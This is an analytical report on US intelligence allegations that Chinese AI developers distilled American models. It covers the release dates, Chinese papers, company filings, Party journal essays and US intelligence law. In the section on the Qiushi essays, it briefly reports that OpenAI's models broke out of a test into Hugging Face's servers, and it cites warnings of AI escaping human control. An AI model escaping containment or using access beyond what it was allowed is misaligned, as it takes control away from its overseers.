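| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
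| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and many other models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models' programming and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 |
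| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and data from Claude Opus |

The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found official encouragement of distillation but no instruction to distil American models.

Few public documents from intelligence agencies are this specific, but the agencies give details only of their conclusions. They list models, periods and skills, but don't say how many accounts each company used, give examples of requests or explain how they identified the companies. Their overall count is "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic had counted in February would probably be enough to justify.

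It is also unclear how much of the advisory is new. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical details with other AI companies and the authorities, so the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the agencies may rest partly on the same evidence. Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai appear in the advisory but not on Anthropic's list, though OpenAI had already told Congress about several developers without naming them.

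### Dates that do not fit

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Those dates are inconsistent with the agencies' list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1.

| American model on the list | Released | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
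| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The remaining two names don't exactly match any OpenAI product. "GPT-4 Nano" is probably GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025, and "GPT-4 Mini" could be either GPT-4.1 mini or the older GPT-4o mini. So at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, and three came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly used them.

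The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models. DeepSeek released new versions of V3 in March 2025 and of R1 in May, followed by V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have helped to train the May version of R1, and GPT-5 could have helped to train V3.2. But this doesn't explain how DeepSeek could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, unless the period actually ran to the end of the year. Perhaps the agencies combined a list of models from one source with dates from another. American companies give some customers early access to new models, but a Chinese competitor is unlikely to have received it.

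The passage on MiniMax has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models MiniMax allegedly used to improve M2. A later version, M2.1, came out in December and would fit the timeline.

These errors make the advisory poor evidence about the version of R1 that shook the stock market in January 2025. Of the models on the advisory's list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one small model were available in time to be used for R1. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 seemed to rival. The advisory also doesn't link distillation to V4, DeepSeek's newest large model when the agencies were writing. The errors don't clear DeepSeek, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic base their accusations on their own records.

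The case against the original R1 depends on other evidence. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The House select committee judged in 2025 that distillation was "highly likely". Mahmood adds that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and V3 could have learned to do this from that text.

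The Moonshot AI entry includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that the company could use without an OpenAI account. The agencies therefore seem to have listed American models that Moonshot AI used in any way, not just those it used without permission. They also say that Moonshot AI took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had probably finished most of the pre-training by then, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the later stages of training.

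### Baidu and the other missing names

The agencies did not name Baidu, ByteDance or Tencent. They introduced their six names with the word "including", so they did not claim that the list was complete. A company may be missing because it doesn't distil American models, because nobody noticed that it does, or because the agencies had reasons not to name it. ByteDance's absence fits Zhu Wenjia's statement that his team decided against distillation. Baidu has published too little about its training data for outsiders to tell whether it distils American models.

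### China's reply

The Chinese embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The day after the September advisory, the foreign ministry urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately answer the AP's questions.

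The commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

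The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but complain that the Chinese companies gained access without permission and broke the American developers' terms of use. Distilling a downloaded Chinese model isn't equivalent, because the model's licence often allows it. American developers are open to a similar complaint, though, because they trained their models on text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it.

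Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the foreign ministry had not answered any of the allegations about particular companies, and that no company was known to have done so either. This silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that denied one detail would invite questions about the rest and might have to reveal how it trains its models. But DeepSeek could have pointed out in one sentence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out eight months after R1.

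Chinese officials were more flexible in private. American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Reuters reported in an article that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). According to an unnamed US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

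It is uncertain whether any of this counts as theft. Distillation isn't illegal in general, and the second Just Security article calls it a "novel question" whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets.

### How much distillation explains

The September advisory describes distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows only how much the companies wanted the data, and they may have wanted it because it was cheap rather than essential. The first Just Security article, written before the advisory and in favour of tougher action, concluded more cautiously that the campaigns were clearly valuable to the Chinese companies, but that the public record did not show how central they were to any one company.

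The US official who described the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and published no figures. Each side also had an interest in its own version, since the official's account lets Washington blame China's progress on rule-breaking, while the other gives Chinese engineers more of the credit.

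Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for years. Mahmood argues that distillation would naturally produce such a steady lag, while independent innovation would be very unlikely to. But the lag has varied from four to 14 months in the Epoch AI analysis he cites.

Other kinds of imitation could also produce a regular lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers talk or change jobs, or when a laboratory rebuilds a rival's method from public information. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. With little public information to go on, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

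On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," the Associated Press reported. His conclusion would follow if a Chinese model learned only by copying. But developers also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, and a model trained this way can find solutions that the model it was distilled from never produced.

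The benefit probably varies by skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the gains as "very jagged". A developer with no training system of its own for a particular skill can improve enormously with a little data from the best model. Much other distillation is routine, such as cleaning up existing data, and a developer could use many different models for it.

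Kratsios of the White House argued that distilled models appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. But he also wrote that they lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI likewise thought that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3.

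### From requests to results

The records end when an answer leaves the American company's server, so they don't show whether the Chinese developer used the answer, threw it away or found that it made the model worse.

The effect of distilled data is hard to judge from its amount. If each exchange Anthropic counted produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, about one for every 110,000 it used to pre-train V4-Pro. All three developers together would have collected about 32 billion tokens, far short of the few trillion Zhu meant when he spoke of distilled data. The exchanges in Anthropic's records therefore can't have been the source of most of a Chinese model's general knowledge.

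But developers use much less data in the later stages of training, and a small, well-chosen set can change how a model behaves. Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's first campaign probably produced only a few thousand examples. When a developer uses Claude as a grader, the answer may be just a score, so the number of tokens means almost nothing.

Anthropic's figures also cover only the requests to Claude that the company detected. No American company can see all of the distillation, because a Chinese developer can collect data from several companies' models. American companies share some information about distillation, but the first Just Security article reports that they limit what they share because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

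Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the American data, and comparing the results. Only the Chinese developer could do that, and it has little reason to publish the answer. The Just Security article calls for sanctions but accepts that the gain is "difficult to measure from the outside", and Mahmood makes a similar concession.

A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would require the US government to name the companies responsible and describe their methods. It could also lead to findings on how much each company depends on distillation. Government investigators could count requests more accurately by combining the records of several American companies, but they would still lack the second model for comparison.

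American defences might provide a rough test of whether distillation has helped Chinese models. In the September advisory, the agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful. If Chinese models then fell further behind in the skills being distilled, such as coding by agents, but kept up in others, that would be good evidence that distillation had helped. A general slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the United States also tightened its controls on chips and rented computing power in November.

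## Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official texts

American companies' records don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves their servers. Chinese researchers sometimes describe this in the papers they publish on how they trained their models. Analysts regularly use such papers for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material and is unrelated to open-source software. They also use patents, company accounts, tenders, job advertisements and official speeches.

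### From a document to a judgement

Analysts save copies of the documents they collect because Chinese web pages often disappear. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, and links to both the original and an archived copy. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, and expected AI to match that work within six months to a year. Liu broke off a passage about communism with "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". The post is good evidence of what one DeepSeek engineer expects, but foreign readers see only what Liu thought the censors would allow.

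Translation can change a text's meaning. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, as Hannas and Chang pointed out in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). An official who calls for "AI 安全" may want to prevent accidents, keep out foreign spies or protect the Party, and the translator must infer which from context.

Analysts also need to know who wrote a document. Many Chinese names look the same in Latin letters, so analysts compare addresses, email accounts and co-authors. Military units often publish under a cover number, which analysts have to match to an organisation, for example by finding a tender with the same address. Even a correct match doesn't necessarily mean the research is military, because a university with links to the arms industry also does plenty of civilian research.

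Analysts then look for other documents from the same institution. In 2021, Georgetown University's CSET searched more than 66,000 procurement records from Chinese military units and state arms makers and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Contracts are much better evidence than papers of what the military is buying, though secret purchases would be missing from these records.

| Document | What it is good evidence of | Common mistake |
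|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Researchers tried a method | Assuming that anyone uses it |
| Patent application | Someone wanted legal protection for an idea | Assuming that a product exists |
| Tender or contract | An institution planned to buy something, or bought it | Assuming that it works |
| Job advertisement | An employer wants a skill | Assuming that the employer found it |
| Audited accounts | What a company earned and spent | Treating spending as ability |
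| Official plan | What leaders want | Treating a target as a forecast |

Most of these documents also appear late. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and by then a Chinese developer may have replaced its main model several times.

Finally, analysts state how probable their conclusions are and how confident they are in them. In May 2025, Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, wrote that Chinese models "likely" trailed American ones by three to six months, and that closing the gap cheaply was "very likely" to win users for China. On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quality of the evidence. A policymaker would want to know whether an analyst's estimate of 70% is based on one document or 50.

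### Three hundred documents on distillation

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents on distillation in China. AsiaOne's republished version, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes three papers.

| Date | Researchers | American models | What they did |
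|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | o1, GPT-4o mini | Picked about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on 10,750 bilingual examples |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Generated training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models |
| February 2026 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan | GPT-4o | Generated plans for agents that work together on programming, to help train a smaller model to organise such work |

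These papers show that Chinese researchers trained models on answers from American models, which American usage logs do not show. The researchers also had no reason to claim falsely that they had used American models.

But none of the three papers is evidence that a flagship model depended on American data. The Shanghai researchers further trained a model Alibaba had already released, so their work doesn't show how Alibaba made it. Alibaba's paper is more relevant because its own staff wrote it, but it covers smaller models. The 2026 paper used GPT-4o, which was then 21 months old. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors, which gives teams that distil the newest American models good reason not to publish, so the public papers may overrepresent small, harmless projects.

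Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. It relied on documents other than papers, which showed that companies had developed software to automate the process and that specialist workers were preparing material for training smaller models. Together, these are better evidence of regular use than another paper would be.

The number of documents that mention distillation does not show how often someone copied an American model, because the stronger model need not be American. A company that advertises for distillation experience may want to shrink DeepSeek's V4-Pro into something that runs on a factory computer. The government documents fit this reading, since they encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

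The review also can't show how common the practice is. Reuters chose documents about distillation, and Chinese researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year. Estimating the share would require drawing a random sample of papers on training language models and counting how many use outputs from American models. Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation matters, and 300 documents selected this way can't settle the question.

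### Eighty papers with military links

A few months earlier, Reuters had reviewed more than 80 papers and patents with the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow, analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen further cases, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The article describes four cases:

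- Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, to run entirely inside military networks.
- Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku write training examples for a program that classifies social media posts.
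- Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone that had lost contact with its base.
- At the Academy of Military Sciences, a team distilled a program that recognises targets, so that it could run on field equipment in simulated operations at sea.

As Reuters describes the cases, only those of Unit 96941 and the North University of China involve an American model, although the headline is about American models. Making a drone's image-processing model smaller is ordinary engineering, and the researchers could have distilled a larger model of their own. Without a breakdown of all the papers, readers can't tell how many are about American models rather than making models smaller.

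The American models in the article weren't the best available either. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Unit 96941's researchers published their paper in 2025. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the three models Anthropic introduced in March 2024. Cheung argued that military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to transfer than right answers. That may be true of papers the article doesn't describe, but its two examples with American models are about summarising code and writing sample posts, which need little reasoning.

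According to Reuters, Unit 96941's researchers used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code, but they also wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. Sending secret code to OpenAI's servers would have contradicted that view. They may have sent only less sensitive code and kept the secret code for the Chinese model. An analyst would have to read the paper's description of its data to find out which code they sent.

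A simulated operation does not show that a weapon has been deployed, and military academics need publications for their careers just as civilian ones do. But published papers can also understate the Chinese military's capabilities, because it wouldn't publish a paper about its best system. The review is firm evidence only that people in military institutions obtained American models' outputs and trained on them, even though Anthropic, for one, does not offer Claude commercially in China. Analysts would need contracts, training manuals or secret sources to learn whether any unit uses the resulting systems.

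### Research centres and an early survey

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who wrote the comments for the Senate, are analysts at CSET. They previously managed the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material and taught document analysis. CSET publishes its findings, so officials, journalists and other researchers can look up the Chinese sources behind them.

Hannas and Chang told senators in December 2023 that the United States probably had fewer than 100 analysts who could follow Chinese science and technology in the original language, while China had about 100,000 specialists monitoring foreign science. The Chinese figure covers people who monitor the whole world, and the American one only people who monitor China. The American figure also comes from Hannas and Chang's own earlier work, and they were asking for a national centre for their own discipline. Even if the American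 figure were ten times higher, though, China would still have about 100 times as many specialists.

They also cited a claim, used in both countries, that open sources provide 85% of intelligence on science and technology. The figure is hard to check because it's unclear what to count, and a single intercepted message might matter more than a thousand papers.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which produced the *Two Loops* report, is a research body of Congress. Leaders of both parties appoint its 12 commissioners. It holds public hearings, commissions studies and publishes annual reports, whose detailed notes make its sources easy to trace. Its mandate is to study how economic ties with China affect American security, so it has more reason to look for threats than for signs that a threat is exaggerated.

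In April 2023, Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao published a study of 26 large Chinese models for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. They emphasised how government, companies and universities worked together to build the models. Hannas and Chang quoted their conclusion that the top Chinese models were "not far behind the state of the art" in the West. That June, Ding and Xiao also wrote "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" with Helen Toner in Foreign Affairs. Hannas and Chang cited this article as an argument that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down for the sake of safety. The two pieces don't strictly contradict each other, since a gap that engineers consider small may still be large enough to reassure policymakers.

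The survey's list of developers is now more outdated than its estimate of the gap. DeepSeek did not exist when the survey appeared, and Moonshot AI was only weeks old. Private startups and internet companies now build most of the leading Chinese models, although Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University, still fits the older pattern. An agency that had watched only the institutions prominent in early 2023 would have missed DeepSeek, which alarmed investors in January 2025. Models have also grown. In 2022, CSET found that the main Chinese projects had tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has around three trillion.

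### Company accounts

Before Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, outsiders could only guess at the finances of the leading Chinese startups. Both companies had to publish a prospectus with audited accounts. These are some of the figures for 2024:

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 million yuan (about $43 million) | $31 million |
| Spending on research and development | 2.2 billion yuan (about $305 million) | $189 million |
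| Research spending per dollar of revenue | About $7 | About $6 |

In 2024, Z.ai spent about 70% of its research budget, or roughly $215 million, on computing services. At an assumed $2 an hour for a chip as fast as an H100, that would pay for around 12,000 chips running all year. By the rule of six, pre-training GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released in 2025, would take about 6 million H100-hours if the chips ran at a fifth of their theoretical 16-bit speed (which is half their theoretical eight-bit speed). That would cost about $12 million, or 6% of the 2024 computing budget. The difference is far too large to be explained by the assumed rental price or by comparing a 2024 budget with a 2025 model. Most of the money must have gone on experiments, other models and later stages of training, which a shortage of chips would affect first.

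MiniMax's accounts also show that it earned over 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, so foreign sanctions could hurt it far more than they would hurt a company that sells mainly to Chinese offices. Z.ai has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, a risk its prospectus had to cover.

Auditors check a company's accounts but not the technical details of its models. A prospectus can establish how much a company spent on computing, but Hong Kong filings often call suppliers "Supplier A" or "Supplier B" and seldom reveal whose chips the company used. The figures also go out of date quickly. The estimate of $2 billion in combined annualised revenue for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI is more current than the prospectus, but it is weaker evidence because it projects revenue from a short period over a year and nobody has audited it.

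DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have not published audited accounts. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent have published theirs for years, but they combine spending on language models with the costs of advertising, shopping, games and cloud services. The most detailed accounts therefore come from two medium-sized companies that may not be typical of the others.

### The register of approved services

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a government security review before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a register of the services that pass, with the company's name, its province and the date. By the end of 2024, the register contained 302 services, 238 of them added that year.

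An analyst can use the register to find developers unknown abroad, then look up their owners in company records. Approval dates can also give a little warning of a launch. Apps built on another developer's approved model must display the model's name and registration number, so users in China can see which model is behind a chatbot.

The register doesn't measure quality, because the review is largely about content and a weak model can pass by avoiding forbidden subjects. There are also fewer serious developers than entries, since many registered services are specialised products for hospitals, shops or local governments. A company doesn't need to register a model that it uses only internally or offers only abroad, so the most capable model in China could be missing from the register.

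### Reading a Party journal for intent

Official texts are the main public evidence of what China's leaders intend to do about AI. On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, apparently a pen name. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

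*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on extinction risk in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan's reading depends as much on the journal's standing as on the words, because the same sentence written by a Chinese professor in a newspaper would have revealed little about the Party.

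A comparison with an earlier text supports Sheehan. In July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote about the risk on Qiushi's website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), just after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. Zhong attributed the idea of a threat to human survival to Elon Musk, quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun against it, and blamed America's neglect of safety. In November, Qing Yuan stated the danger in the printed journal without attributing it to anyone.

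Much of the wording had barely changed. Both texts state that AI must always remain under human control, and both oppose countries that put their own security above that of others. Repeated phrases usually express settled policy, so analysts pay more attention to new sentences.

English headlines translate 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, but some Chinese readers take the term more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence. If Qing Yuan meant only that AI is advancing rapidly, the sentence is further from the fears of American researchers, though it refers to a threat to human survival under either reading.

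The warning takes up one sentence of the essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan used all these dangers to argue that no country can manage AI alone. The essay recommends leaving industry room to experiment, criticises unilateral export controls, and proposes that countries first cooperate on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for slower development, and none of its proposals would do much about a model that escapes human control.

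So the essay could be a sincere warning, an argument for international bodies in which China has a large say, or both. The warning may also have been meant to prepare officials for an agreement with the United States. Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days later, and Trump announced afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. But even after the summit, on 27 November, Qiushi's website published a shorter version of the essay that repeated the warning word for word and left out the proposals.

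Other official writers have different priorities. In a September essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). His greatest concern was social stability, and he didn't mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke (2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). Because Chen runs a ministry, his essay is probably a better guide to what the security services will do than the Qiushi essay, which may represent only the journal's own view.

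The Chinese government's actions would be stronger evidence than either essay. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks that worried American researchers. If Beijing required developers to test for loss of control before release, and punished one that didn't, the translation of 智能爆发 would matter much less to analysts.

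### Access gets narrower

Foreign analysts can read fewer Chinese documents than they could ten years ago. Victor (2024), in *China’s Thickening Information Fog*, an article in a CIA journal, described how access had narrowed. Victor, a former senior China analyst at the US Department of Defense, interviewed specialists inside and outside government. Several of the changes affect the sources that AI analysts use:

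- From 2021, the authorities published only a fraction of court rulings online.
- After a data security law that year, the internet regulator told data providers to limit foreign access to company registrations, patents, tenders, academic journals and statistical yearbooks.
- In 2023, foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main archive of Chinese journals and theses. Some access returned in 2024, but some journals related to national security stayed closed.
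- China also limited some foreign access to Wind, a database with records of who owns Chinese companies.

Official policy is also harder to follow. MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, found that ministries published 88% of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. China did not publish its latest five-year plan for science and innovation, which would have been an obvious starting point for studying its AI policy.

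Researchers also find it harder to interview people in China. The Ministry of State Security became prominent on social media in 2023, and the authorities warn the public about foreign spies. Police questioned employees of an American consulting firm and detained employees of another that investigates companies for investors. About 15,000 American students a year went to China in the early 2010s, but only 700 did in 2023. Some of the students who no longer go would have become the analysts Hannas and Chang want to hire.

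Victor thought the most important cause might be political rather than legal. Xi makes decisions within a smaller circle, so fewer people have useful information. This matters less for AI than for military planning, because companies make many of the important decisions about models and need to attract customers, staff and investors. DeepSeek, for example, still publishes long reports on its methods.

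The decline also looks steeper because analysts often compare the present with the 2000s and early 2010s, which were unusually open. In the early years of the People's Republic, the CIA had to rely on refugees and smuggled newspapers. Most of the specialists Victor describes believed they could work around the restrictions, and Victor thought American intelligence agencies were almost certainly underusing what was still public.

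The record since 2024 is also mixed. Reuters could still assemble its 300 documents in 2026, including patents, job advertisements and government papers, and its military review included a study published that year. The Hong Kong listings made previously private company accounts public. But nobody can tell how much material has disappeared, because there is no way to count papers that researchers chose not to publish or that a database no longer shows to foreigners.

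Publishing findings from a public Chinese source can lead Beijing to restrict it. In 2023, other China analysts criticised two Washington think tanks for citing public Chinese sources in work on security risks, after which Beijing restricted the sources. Victor suggested that intelligence agencies consider protecting fragile public sources as they protect secret ones, for example by obscuring where a fact came from. That could keep a database open for longer. But the main advantage of a public document is that sceptical readers can look it up, and readers outside government can't do that if agencies hide their sources.

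## Secret intelligence and how agencies are organised

Intelligence agencies try to learn in secret what Chinese companies and officials don't publish. They classify nearly all of their findings, so outsiders judge their work from laws, government plans, published assessments, leaks and the accounts of former officials. These sources show fairly well what the agencies are supposed to do about Chinese AI, but very little of what they have found.

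Congress usually passes an intelligence authorization act each year, which sets budgets for the 18 American intelligence agencies and gives them instructions. The two intelligence committees put many of the 2026 act's funding and policy details in a classified annex, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The government requested $81.9 billion for its main intelligence budget for 2027, according to the same committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The government has not disclosed how much of this would pay for watching Chinese AI companies.

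### What secret sources could add

Human intelligence comes from people who pass on information, such as an engineer at an AI company or an official who supervises it. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted calls and messages and, in practice, also from computers that an agency has broken into. Imagery intelligence comes from satellites and aircraft. The table shows what each could in principle reveal about a Chinese AI developer.

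| Unknown | Human sources | Intercepted communications | Imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | An engineer's account of test results | Internal test reports, perhaps the weights | Nothing |
| Plans | What managers have decided | Schedules, budgets and hiring plans | New buildings |
| State direction | What an official told the company | Calls between officials and managers | Nothing |
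| Compute | How many chips the company has | Orders, rental contracts and usage logs | Buildings, power and cooling |

An agency that copied the weights of an unreleased model could run the same tests on it that CAISI runs on published ones. The results would be far better evidence than an engineer's opinion. A single secret document could also settle a question about compute that outsiders can only estimate. For example, Epoch AI had to infer the type of chip at Huawei's Horinger site from the dates when Huawei sold each type, and a delivery note would show whether that inference was right.

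Recruiting human sources in China is dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources in the two years from 2010. The CIA has since tried to rebuild, setting up mission centres for China and for technology in 2021 and releasing recruitment videos in Mandarin in 2025. An AI developer also has few useful sources to recruit. DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 researchers and engineers, but few of them would know both how good the next model is and how many chips the company has.

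A human source can also be wrong. Employees who believe in their company's work, for example, may sincerely overrate an unfinished model. To take invented numbers, suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a Chinese company has a secret model as good as the best American one, and a source then tells them that it does. If the source would say this in 80% of cases where it was true and 10% of cases where it was false, the probability rises only to about 47% (0.08 ÷ 0.17). Analysts would therefore want confirmation even from a source who is usually right.

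Interception can produce too much material. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported in 2014, the NSA had broken into Huawei's networks and read the emails of many employees. The agency had more data than it knew what to do with, according to one document quoted by the German magazine Der Spiegel. Someone has to translate such material and recognise what matters, and a linguist who has never trained a model may not understand a line in a training log.

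Government satellites, like commercial ones, cannot show what a chip is calculating. The government also buys commercial images, mostly through the National Reconnaissance Office, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency decides what the intelligence agencies and the military need. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained that poor coordination between the two had caused shortfalls in basic imagery, and ordered them to report on their progress every quarter.

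The House Intelligence Committee (2026) wants to enforce restrictions on satellite companies under contract with the US government, to stop them releasing sensitive images that could harm national security. If officials interpreted "sensitive" broadly, research groups such as Epoch AI might lose some of the images they use to estimate China's compute, and outsiders could find it harder to check the government's claims.

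### What American agencies have been told to do

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. It gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities so that agencies would better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and chip companies. Its main purpose was to protect American technology, but agencies that watch for Chinese spies also learn what those spies are looking for. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on which the memorandum was based and had officials review the measures that followed from that order. He didn't revoke the memorandum then, but his own plan soon became a better guide to policy.

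The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. The intelligence agencies were to work on this with the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. Including CAISI made sense because its staff know how to test a model, which many intelligence officers don't. The plan also called for regular net assessments, which would compare the United States with its competitors. These were to cover how quickly each country's military and intelligence agencies were adopting AI, not how good its best models were.

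A plan can set priorities, but only Congress can provide money and impose legal duties. The intelligence act for 2026 became law in December 2025 as Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The table lists the act's main provisions relevant to Chinese AI, proposals that Congress dropped, and some proposals that the intelligence committees approved in 2026.

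| Provision | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove DeepSeek's application from the agencies' national security systems | 2026 act | Law |
| Put one manager in charge of intelligence collection on China | 2026 act | Law |
| Write a strategy for collecting and sharing intelligence on emerging technologies | 2026 act | Law |
| List Chinese companies and institutes that support the military | 2026 act | Law |
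| Produce net assessments of China | House bill for 2026 | Dropped |
| Reform open-source intelligence | House bill for 2026 | Dropped |
| Extend the DeepSeek ban to products of other blacklisted Chinese companies | Senate bill for 2027 | Proposed |
| Share threat intelligence with American AI developers | Senate bill for 2027 | Proposed |
| Assess the risks before licensing AI exports | Senate bill for 2027 | Proposed |
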